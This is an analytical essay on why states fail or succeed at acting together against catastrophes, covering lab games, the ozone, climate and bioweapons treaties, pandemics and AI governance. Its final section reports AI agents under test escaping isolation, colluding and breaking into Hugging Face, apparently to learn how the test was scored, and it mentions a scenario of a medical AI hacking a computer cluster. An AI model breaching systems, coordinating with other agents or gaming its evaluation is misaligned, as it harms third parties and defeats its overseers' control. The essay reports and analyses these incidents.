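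Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that an uncertain threshold undermined cooperation, but the second row is weak evidence for this. They calculate that a group facing that much uncertainty would maximise its average earnings by paying about $107, which would leave a 56% chance of disaster. Actual groups paid almost that much. They failed more often than the groups in the first row mainly because avoiding disaster had become too expensive. They still cooperated far more than selfish players, who would have paid about $11 in total.

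The groups that received a warning are better evidence of a coordination failure. After the vaguer warning, complete safety was worth paying for, but groups contributed well below the amount needed. After the sharper warning, players contributed significantly more in the second half of the game than players who had no warning. Their chance of escaping the loss rose from 42% to 61%, but with ten groups in each condition, the increase could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups reached the $132 needed for complete safety. A group that contributed $120 had a 50% chance of losing, which left each member with $11 on average. If each member had contributed another $2, everyone would have been safe and kept $18.

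The sharper warning still left a margin of 10% either side of the expected target, while some of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups succeeded when the margin was about 3%. Neither figure shows how precisely climate scientists would have to locate a real threshold, because the tolerable margin depends on the size of the loss and the cost of preventing it. It would be wider for a disaster that countries feared more. A warning can also arrive too late to be useful, because a threshold is often easiest to locate when it is already close.

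### People who bear the loss later

In all of these games, the people who decide whether to pay also suffer the loss. Hauser, Rand and colleagues removed that personal stake in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Players were put in groups of five, called generations, and each player could take up to 20 units from a pool of 100. The pool refilled for the next generation if the group took 50 units or fewer in total; otherwise, all later generations got nothing.

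About 68% of participants took no more than their fair share of ten units, but no pool survived to the fourth generation. One or two greedy people were usually enough to exhaust a pool. When each generation instead voted on how much to take, and everyone received the median amount, all 20 pools survived throughout.

The voting rule accounts for much of this improvement. If each of five people has an independent 68% chance of choosing restraint, all five will do so only 15% of the time, but at least three, enough to win the vote, will do so 81% of the time. Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did, and the share who chose restraint rose by 20 percentage points.

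A vote that bound only three of the five members mostly failed to preserve the pool. In simulations that reshuffled the participants' decisions, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone.

*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) reports a similar experiment with 415 people recruited online. Some groups knew that the pool would refill if they took no more than 40 units, while others knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50. Without voting, groups that knew the limit preserved the pool 17% of the time, compared with 23% for groups that did not. With voting, those rates rose to 88% and 85%.

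The effect of doubt was too small to detect in these groups, perhaps because so many of those without voting would have failed anyway. When Balmford and colleagues used the same decisions to simulate many more groups, doubt reduced the success rate from 19% to 8% without voting and from 90% to 78% with it. Binding votes therefore seem to offset much of the damage. But a country can use this remedy only at home, because a vote among countries doesn't bind those that refuse to take part.

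### What student games can show about states

Because the experimenters changed one rule at a time and mostly assigned people to groups at random, they can show that an unknown threshold causes people to behave differently. The experiments are much less useful for predicting how often countries will succeed. Eight successes in ten groups are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and no successes in ten with a rate as high as about 30%.

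The stakes were also small. Balmford's participants could earn a bonus of at most $1, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student a separate €20 so that nobody could lose money overall. Balmford and colleagues cite research suggesting that the size of the stakes makes little difference, but no experiment can have stakes comparable to national survival.

The games may understate how well states can cooperate, because states, unlike the students who played, can meet for decades, punish free-riders and write treaties that change the rules. But the games may also overstate it, because the players were equally rich, answered to no voters and believed what the experimenters told them about the danger. No player could profit from the disaster or gain by misleading the others about it. Outside the laboratory, the first people to learn of a danger are often those who would have to pay to remove it,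 which gives them a reason to mislead others.

### Concealment

*Man-made Catastrophes and Risk Information Concealment* (2016), by Dmitry Chernov and Didier Sornette, collects disasters in which people who knew about a risk kept it from colleagues, superiors or the public. They often did so because they feared punishment or wanted to protect profits or a reputation.

Chernobyl is one of their examples. A nuclear reactor's control rods are supposed to shut it down, but tests at a plant in Lithuania in 1983 showed that inserting the rods in reactors of this type could briefly raise the power. Soviet designers knew about the fault. The operators at Chernobyl did not understand how dangerous it was when they pressed the emergency shutdown button in April 1986, and the reactor exploded. If they had known what the designers knew, they would probably have kept the reactor out of the state in which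 the fault could destroy it. They failed to recognise the danger because Soviet institutions had reasons to keep quiet about faulty reactors.

Countries can have reasons to delay reporting an outbreak. The first cases of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, but the Chinese government did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until February 2003. A country that reports an outbreak promptly may lose trade and tourists, while much of the benefit goes to other countries, which gain time to prepare. Prompt reporting is therefore a public good, and when countries fail to coordinate on it, the whole world recognises a disease late.

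Case studies of disasters cannot show how common concealment is, because a hidden fault that never hurts anyone usually stays hidden. Perrow made the same point about accidents in general.

### Manufactured doubt

People who profit from a danger can still dispute it after it becomes public. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a small group of American scientists helped the tobacco industry question the evidence on smoking, and how some of them later questioned the evidence on acid rain, ozone depletion and global warming.

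Honest doubt and manufactured doubt can look the same from outside, so the best evidence of which one a company is spreading is what it believed in private. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) took all the available warming projections documented by scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, between 1977 and 2003 and compared them with the temperatures that followed. Most were accurate, and they were at least as good as those of academic and government scientists. The company's scientists also correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age, predicted when human-caused warming would first be detectable, and made a reasonable estimate of how much carbon dioxide the world could emit while keeping warming below 2°C.

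The company said something different in public. Supran told the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that ExxonMobil had exaggerated uncertainties, criticised climate models and feigned ignorance about when warming would become measurable. ExxonMobil says its critics' accusations are false. The study received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that had publicly attacked the company, but its main result comes from comparing company documents with measured temperatures, which other researchers can check.

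Others in the fossil fuel industry shared Exxon's early knowledge. According to Supran and colleagues, the main American oil and gas trade association had known since at least the 1950s that its products could warm the planet, and the coal industry had known since at least the 1960s.

The study of Exxon's projections makes it unlikely that the world recognised climate change late because oil companies kept the science to themselves. If government scientists were making projections of similar quality, then governments, unlike the Chernobyl operators, already had the information they needed. An admission from Exxon would still have been valuable, because people tend to believe a company that speaks against its own interests. But the study measures what the company knew and doesn't measure how much its public statements delayed action.

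The ten-country example suggests that a publicity campaign can prevent cooperation without convincing many people that the threat is unreal. Suppose averting the disaster will take between five and ten contributions, and governments are 95% sure that the threat is real. A contribution is then worth 3.17 to the country that makes it and costs 3, so an agreement can hold. If the campaign lowers governments' confidence to 85%, the contribution is worth only 2.83 and the agreement collapses, although every government still thinks the threat is very probably real. The campaigners could achieve the same result without disputing the threat, by persuading governments that four contributions might be enough.

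By the same reasoning, spreading doubt is worth the money when an agreement is within reach, but not when countries would fail to cooperate anyway. In 1989, a year after governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to assess the evidence, American companies set up the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that disputed climate science. The timing fits this reasoning, but any industry would start lobbying once regulation seemed possible, whether or not it expected countries to agree.

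## When have states acted together in time, and when have they not?

Companies that profit from a danger sometimes fail to stop an agreement to control it. In 1980, American makers and users of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in refrigerators, foam and some spray cans, formed a lobby to resist new controls. Seven years later, governments agreed to halve CFC production.

This section compares eight cases, including ozone depletion. In each, the governments or companies concerned largely accepted the threat, and someone had found or proposed a remedy, so the main question is whether enough governments or companies acted. Few of the threats could have ended humanity, but these cases are the best available record of how states respond to a danger they know about and could do something about.

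### How the ozone treaty held together

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, but other uses kept growing.

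In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by roughly 40% since the mid-1970s. An American satellite had also recorded the loss, but the software that processed its data had marked such low readings as probable errors.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 and gave poorer countries ten more years. Later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out and created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs.

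The United States had good reason to act whatever other countries did. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports that the Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that controls would cost the country $21 billion. The estimated benefits to the country were $1,363 billion if it acted alone and $3,575 billion if other countries joined the treaty. These figures are very rough because most of the benefit came from skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century. But the controls would have been worth their cost even if the agency had overestimated the benefit of acting alone by a factor of sixty.

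Smaller countries might have preferred to let the Americans pay, so the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, first in CFCs and later in products containing them. Losing access to most of the world's market was the kind of penalty that Barrett recommends, and members had a reason to impose it, because otherwise CFC factories could have moved abroad. The first countries to join did not have to bear the cost alone, because the treaty took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

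Substitutes made agreement easier, but they were partly a result of regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there were a market for them. Nobody would buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs remained legal. The treaty created that market, and in 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the Montreal Protocol deserved less credit. Many countries had cut CFCs in the late 1980s by more than it required, as one would expect if they were mostly following their own interests. Self-interest may explain the early cuts, but it explains less well why every country eventually joined. In a simulation published by Paul Newman and colleagues in 2009, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065 without any controls.

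The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China as a major source. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

### Why the climate treaties have done less

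In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney advised the US government that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Governments signed the first climate treaty, the UN climate convention, 13 years later, as long as it took to get from Molina and Rowland's paper to the Montreal Protocol. But the convention set no binding limit on any country's emissions. Even if slow recognition explains all of those 13 years, governments have known about the problem for the 34 years since and have not solved it.

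The costs and benefits of cutting greenhouse gas emissions looked very different from those of protecting the ozone layer. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol called for rich countries to cut their emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels. Sunstein cites an estimate that complying would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it benefits of only $12 billion. American politicians had reason to think their country would lose by joining, and the Senate never approved the treaty. A new calculation would look better, because economists have since raised their estimates of the damage from warming and clean energy has become much cheaper.

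Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target and pays no penalty for missing it. This attracted nearly every country, at the price of shallow commitments, as Barrett's work on treaties would predict. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) covers the newest assessment by the UN Environment Programme, published in October 2026. Emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as the year before. The assessment compares what countries have pledged with the cuts needed for the smallest achievable overshoot of 1.5°C, the lower of the two limits in the Paris Agreement:

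| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | 18% | 45% |
| Pledged | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Even if countries kept every pledge, they would achieve only about a quarter to a third of the emissions cut needed by 2035. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies. Keeping the pledges and making similar efforts afterwards would lower that to 2.6°C, and also meeting net-zero targets would lower it to about 2.1°C.

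Some of the apparent progress in these figures comes from changes in accounting. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of the UN's summary, puts the gap between pledges and the 1.5°C pathway at 16 billion tonnes in 2035. Measured against the pathway in the previous year's report, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. It shrank because the UN now accepts that warming will pass 1.5°C, and its new pathway lets temperatures peak at 1.7–1.8°C before falling. The difference between pledges and policies also narrowed, mainly because the UN removed the American pledge from its calculations after the United States left the Paris Agreement.

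The response window for keeping warming close to 1.5°C throughout has therefore closed. Returning to that level by 2100 would mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, roughly eight years of current emissions, and the UN is unsure whether this is possible. The window for staying below 2°C is still open, and the 2035 gap for that goal is 6 billion tonnes.

The COP31 climate summit in Antalya in November 2026 ended without a main agreement after negotiations ran almost 50 hours over time, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The last draft accepted that temperatures would overshoot 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) attributes the failure to a small group of countries that blocked any reference to fossil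 fuels and a larger group that refused a text without one. In Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, sources in the Turkish presidency instead said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the European Union then objected to provisions on trade.

The Antalya summit's rules made failure likely because decisions require consensus among nearly 200 parties. If each of 195 countries independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only 14% of the time (0.99^195). In practice, negotiators improve their chances by redrafting a text until nobody objects, which helps explain why the texts that pass are often weak. The parties at Antalya did agree on 36 narrower items, including the rules for a work programme on climate finance, but the summit's collapse has increased calls for a different voting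 rule. Majority voting would stop a few countries from blocking a text, but it would not make them carry it out.

The treaties have done some good, and so has cheaper technology. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year after 2016. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) notes that solar power has grown seven times faster than expected since the Paris Agreement, and that many of the 220 or more climate policies reviewed by the UN have reduced emissions. A country that installs solar panels because they are cheaper than coal has no reason to free-ride. Cheap technology can therefore achieve some of what a treaty is meant to achieve, although countries that sell fossil fuels will still lose from the change.

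### Threats that can be tackled alone

Without a treaty, NASA has found nearly all of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and in 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. In 1998 NASA committed to finding at least 90% of these large asteroids within a decade, and it reached that goal around 2010. For much of that period, its search programme cost only about $4 million a year.

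The search was worth paying for on American interests alone. Asteroids of this size strike the Earth about once every 500,000 years. If an impact killed a billion people, that would average 2,000 deaths a year, about 80 of them American. Shulman and Thornley valued a life at $7 million, which would make preventing those 80 deaths worth $560 million a year. The search would pay for itself if it gave even a 1% chance of preventing the impact.

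Asteroid defence as a whole is less complete. Congress asked NASA in 2005 to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by then astronomers had found fewer than half. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft deliberately struck an asteroid roughly 160 metres wide and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. A test on an asteroid that small does not show that anyone could deflect one a kilometre across.

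Fixing the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, also required little agreement between countries. To save memory, many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. A bank would lose money if its computers failed, so it had a strong reason to repair them even if its competitors did not repair theirs. Some coordination was still necessary because banks and power companies depend on one another's systems, and in 1999 governments set up an international centre to share information. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion.

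Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still dispute whether the repairs were the reason. *The Y2K Scare* (Quiggin 2005) argued that much of the spending was unnecessary, since countries and small businesses that had prepared little also had few problems. This is reasonable evidence against the most expensive precautions, such as checking every device in a building. It is weaker evidence that the original faults were harmless, because a small company that did nothing still received repaired software from its suppliers and used a bank that had fixed its own systems.

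Some of the missed faults were serious. After the date changed, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received incorrect results from tests for Down's syndrome. Nobody can find out what would have happened without the repairs, so the dispute over them will probably never be settled. A successful response to an existential threat would leave the same doubt, which might make people less likely to believe the next warning.

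### Smallpox and the poorest countries

Doctors had a vaccine against smallpox from 1796, but the disease was still killing about two million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. The last naturally acquired case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, because rich countries that had eliminated the disease at home still had to keep vaccinating in case travellers brought it back. The United States spent about $150 million on this in 1968. The whole international campaign cost only about $300 million over more than a decade, so rich countries could save money by helping poor ones. Despite the Cold War, the Soviet Union supplied more than a billion doses of vaccine and American experts helped lead the work.

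The biology of smallpox also helped a great deal. The virus infects only humans. Its rash is distinctive, so governments could not easily hide outbreaks and health workers could find cases without a laboratory. Instead of vaccinating everyone, they could isolate each patient and vaccinate the people around them until the virus had nobody left to infect.

Later campaigns show that willingness to cooperate is not enough. In 1988, WHO began a campaign to eradicate polio by 2000, but the disease still circulates. Most people infected with polio have no symptoms, so the virus can spread widely before doctors see a case of paralysis.

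### Weapons that governments did not trust each other to give up

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Inspectors would look for violations, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working.

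The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss controls, and he refused to give up the veto. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Under Gromyko's proposal, the Soviet Union could build bombs in secret after the Americans had destroyed theirs, because inspections would not have begun. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its military sites to inspectors while the Americans still had the only bombs. At the end of the year, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet consent and was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

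It is hard to say whether this was a coordination failure. If both governments would have been safer in a world without nuclear weapons, then mistrust prevented an agreement that would have benefited both. But Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and may have wanted a bomb more than any ban, in which case the obstacle was conflicting interests.

Later agreements achieved part of what Baruch had sought. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections and American security guarantees probably all helped limit the spread. The treaty was more modest than Baruch's proposal because it let five countries keep their weapons.

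Biological weapons were the first whole class of weapon that governments banned. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for other countries. His advisers considered them unreliable in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. An American biological programme might also have encouraged poorer countries to start their own. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, counts 189 member countries today but notes that the convention has no independent body to inspect them.

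The Soviet Union helped create the convention and then broke it on a huge scale. In the 1970s it set up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat, and its biological weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the extent of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected later, the programme had also produced smallpox as a weapon, even though the Soviet Union had done much to eradicate the disease.

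Inspectors would struggle to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons, because a factory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can quickly destroy a stock of bacteria and grow another. Countries spent six years negotiating inspection rules before the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the rules would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets.

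States are still discussing compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists these among seven topics on which a working group should make recommendations to a review conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session, the group had only five days of negotiation left. Delegates had made progress on a body to follow new science, but they still disagreed about whether the convention should make it easier to share biological materials or protect each country's right to restrict exports.

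The Biological Weapons Convention is a partial failure. No country openly has biological weapons, and the ban probably discourages some from developing them. But the Soviet Union hid a large programme for well over a decade, so the small number of known violations is weak evidence that countries are complying.

### Preparing for pandemics after COVID-19

COVID-19 removed most doubt that pandemics are dangerous. WHO estimated that it caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. Companies and a few rich governments produced effective vaccines in less than a year, but sharing them went badly. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

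The World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO calls it legally binding, but it is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits, and it will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. The annex was due in May 2026, but Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that countries asked for more time that month. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) shows that they were still negotiating in November and now hope to adopt the annex in May 2027, more than seven years after the first cases in Wuhan.

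The annex is meant to arrange an exchange. A country that finds a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples of it and its genetic sequence, which companies need to design tests and vaccines. In return, the country would have fair access to the products. Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to provide WHO with 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments as they made them, half as a donation and the rest at affordable prices.

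Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that in July 2026 richer countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Poorer countries objected that nobody could then tell which companies had used their data, so they would have to hand it over with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines made from it. As in 1946, each side worries about giving up its advantage first. But this conflict is easier to settle than the one over the bomb, because both sides gain from a vaccine and can write the exchange into a contract.

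Poorer countries' mistrust has precedents. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days other governments restricted travel from southern Africa.

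Countries amended the International Health Regulations, the older rules on reporting outbreaks, in 2024. They have also created a fund to help poorer countries prepare. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that adequate preparedness would cost about $31 billion a year, including about $10 billion in new international money. The fund raised only about $2 billion in its first years.

### What separates success from failure?

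The table compares the eight cases. Its cost estimates are rough and cover different periods, and several other entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Result | Actors needed | Cost of the remedy | Does acting alone pay? | Can others see cheating? | How visible was the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Success | The main producers, then everyone | $21 billion for the US | Yes, for the US | Yes, from air samples | Clear after 1985 |
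| Smallpox | Success | Every infected country | $300 million | Yes, for most | Yes, from the rash | Obvious |
| Large asteroids | Nearly all found | One | $4 million a year at first | Yes, for the US | Does not matter | Known from craters and Jupiter |
| Y2K | Few failures | Each organisation for itself | $300–600 billion | Yes | Matters little | Almost none beforehand |
| Baruch Plan | Failure | The US and the Soviet Union at least | A decisive weapon | No | Only with inspectors | Obvious after Hiroshima |
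| Biological weapons | Partial failure | Every country able to make them | Little money | Disputed | Rarely | Mostly hidden |
| Climate change | Partial failure | All large emitters | Trillions of dollars | Rarely at first, now more often | Mostly | Slow, now measurable |
| Pandemic preparedness | Partial failure | A few for vaccines, all for reporting | $31 billion a year | Yes at home, often no for reporting | Partly | Obvious after 2020 |

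The most promising explanation is that states act together in time when the actors that matter most gain from doing their part even if others do less than they should. This was true of every success and not clearly true of any failure (see the fifth column). Self-interest is not sufficient, however, since governments have neglected domestic pandemic preparedness measures that would probably repay their cost.

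The ability to detect cheating seems to help when each country's safety depends on what the others do. It let countries curb illegal production of chemicals banned under the ozone treaty. Without it, the Soviet Union was able to expand Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons program. But countries can see most of one another's carbon emissions and still not cut them enough, because the Paris Agreement imposes no penalty for falling short.

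Visible harm and low cost explain less than one might expect about whether states act together in time. Hiroshima did not produce an agreement on nuclear weapons, whereas organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computer faults that had done very little damage. These cases suggest that even a very frightening event may not make states cooperate. It can make them recognise a threat, but each country still has its reasons to free-ride or mistrust its rivals.

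Eight cases can prove very little about any of this. A feature that has no effect but is present in four of the eight cases by chance would match the four successes exactly only once in 70 times. But anyone comparing the cases can think of many features, and with 20 such irrelevant ones, there is about a 25% chance that at least one would match the successes perfectly.

The judgements in the table also come from people who know how each case ended. Replacing CFCs now looks cheap, but in the early 1980s industry predicted heavy costs. Whether climate change is a partial failure and the asteroid survey a success also depends on the standard used, since the survey found the large asteroids but did not have to stop one. The successes influenced the conditions that are supposed to explain them. For example, regulation created the market for CFC substitutes.

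Famous cases may also make states look worse at restraint than they are. Grace argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people too readily assume that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Her examples of restraint include human cloning, genetic modification of humans, geoengineering, nuclear power and some kinds of medical research. Countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, although it might give them an advantage and no global treaty forbids it. After a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

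Her list is a useful corrective, because a technology that nobody develops attracts much less attention than an arms race. But she looked for examples of restraint and did not count the technologies that went ahead, so her list has the same weakness as a list of ignored warnings that came true. Some of the restraint was also harmful. By her account, American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against a common type of streptococcus for about thirty years, while the infection killed roughly half a million people a year.

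Unlike carbon dioxide, many of her examples involve technologies that governments restricted before much of the economy depended on them. Banning human cloning closed no factories and put hardly anyone out of work. If acting early made restraint possible, a government that waits for conclusive evidence of harm may find that the technology has become too valuable to give up. Late recognition would then cause a failure to coordinate even if the physical danger were still years away.

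## Is the response to AI risk held back by recognition or by coordination?

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that society was already taking the dangers of AI more seriously than many people concerned about AI risk had expected. Their stories of catastrophe relied on what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which people either fail to see the danger until it is too late or do little about it. In one such story, written by Marius Hobbhahn in 2022, a medical AI hacks into a large computer cluster, and people forget incidents like this as quickly as they forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert objected that people would worry much more about such an incident than about an oil spill, which is familiar, because the harm would come from a new and poorly understood technology that was becoming more powerful every year.

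Barnett thought events had since strengthened Schubert's case. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, and leading researchers had signed a statement warning of extinction. AI had done little harm by then, so they were responding to a future danger. Barnett expected rules to become stricter as AI grew more capable. He gave a 60–90% probability that, before 2035, the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models, such as testing a model in a simulation or using a second model as a lie detector. He worried more that governments would rush out badly designed rules than that they would ignore AI.

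### How the forecast has fared

Biden's order made developers of the largest models share the results of safety tests with the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Other governments have gone further. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for makers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. California's SB 53, which covers the most powerful models, took effect in January 2026, and New York's equivalent will follow in January 2027. But in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

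Barnett was therefore right that governments would pay attention, but they have not steadily tightened the rules as AI improved. SB 53 comes closest to fulfilling his forecast. It requires large developers to publish how they manage the risk that a model will evade their oversight, but it lets them choose their own tests.

The forecast has eight years left, from 2027 to 2034. If the chance of adopting such rules is the same each year, it must be between 11% and 25% a year to give the 60–90% overall chance that Barnett expected. If Trump blocks the rules until he leaves office in January 2029, it must be between 14% and 32% in each of the six remaining years.

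### When does a warning shot lead to action?

Barnett expected people to learn from small failures of AI before they faced large ones. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit organisation that wants to halt work on more capable AI, are much less hopeful. In 2026 they listed what a warning shot (an alarming event short of catastrophe) needs if it is to produce an effective response:

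1. It is likely to happen at all.
2. It happens while there is still time to prevent the catastrophe.
3. It is visceral enough to make an impression.
4. It is sudden, because people get used to gradual change.
5. It surprises people enough to make them reconsider their beliefs.
6. People blame AI for it, whether or not AI was really responsible.
7. It turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
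8. Somebody has a suitable policy ready and is in a position to promote it.

The researchers applied the first seven criteria to five kinds of event. They left out the eighth because it depends more on preparation than on the event.

| Event | What would help | What would get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic started with AI's help | Sudden, shocking and deadly | Investigators might never trace it to AI, and people would want AI's help to fight it |
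| AI in military command | Armies already use it | Most of it is secret and gradual, and armies want more |
| Armed robots used by soldiers or police | Frightening to watch | People get used to each step, and robots spare soldiers' lives |
| Much better software for drones | Could alarm military experts | Governments would probably invest more in AI |
| A cyberattack on power, water or fuel | Disrupts daily life, and AI's part in it may be easy to detect | Such attacks are familiar, and companies would offer AI as the defence |

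They concluded that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response, so governments should not wait for one.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another reason for pessimism. It argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to stop it. Any disaster that people survived would therefore probably involve a weaker AI, and companies could argue that the solution is a smarter one. The supplement compares this with COVID-19. Researchers still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but the possibility that it did was not enough to make governments ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

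The supplement also gives an example of a shock that produced a drastic response. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. This precedent is disturbing, but it supports MIRI's eighth criterion because it shows officials responding to a crisis with plans they already had.

MIRI's researchers may still be too pessimistic about warning shots taken together. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the first seven criteria, it would have only a 21% chance of meeting all seven. With ten such events, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one would meet them all is about 90%. Real events are not independent, because the same companies and governments respond each time and people may become used to incidents. The researchers also accept that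 good policy might come from many small steps, as Grace expects, rather than one large shock. But in Tan's race model, even a warning that everyone understood would not stop a player certain that its rival would go ahead.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated, but that the agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

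The intrusion is not one of the cases MIRI's researchers graded, so the verdicts below are debatable. The opinion poll comes from AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

| Criterion | Did the intrusion meet it? |
|---|---|
| Early enough | Probably |
| Visceral | Barely, because it injured nobody and interrupted no essential service |
| Sudden | Partly, because the attack took three days but the details emerged over six weeks |
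| Surprising | Yes for most people, less so for researchers who had seen smaller incidents |
| Blamed on AI | Yes, and OpenAI accepted that its agents were responsible |
| Backlash | Some: in a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast |
| Policy ready | Yes, but lawmakers did not agree on one |

The poll cannot show how much the intrusion changed people's minds, since they may have thought the same in June.

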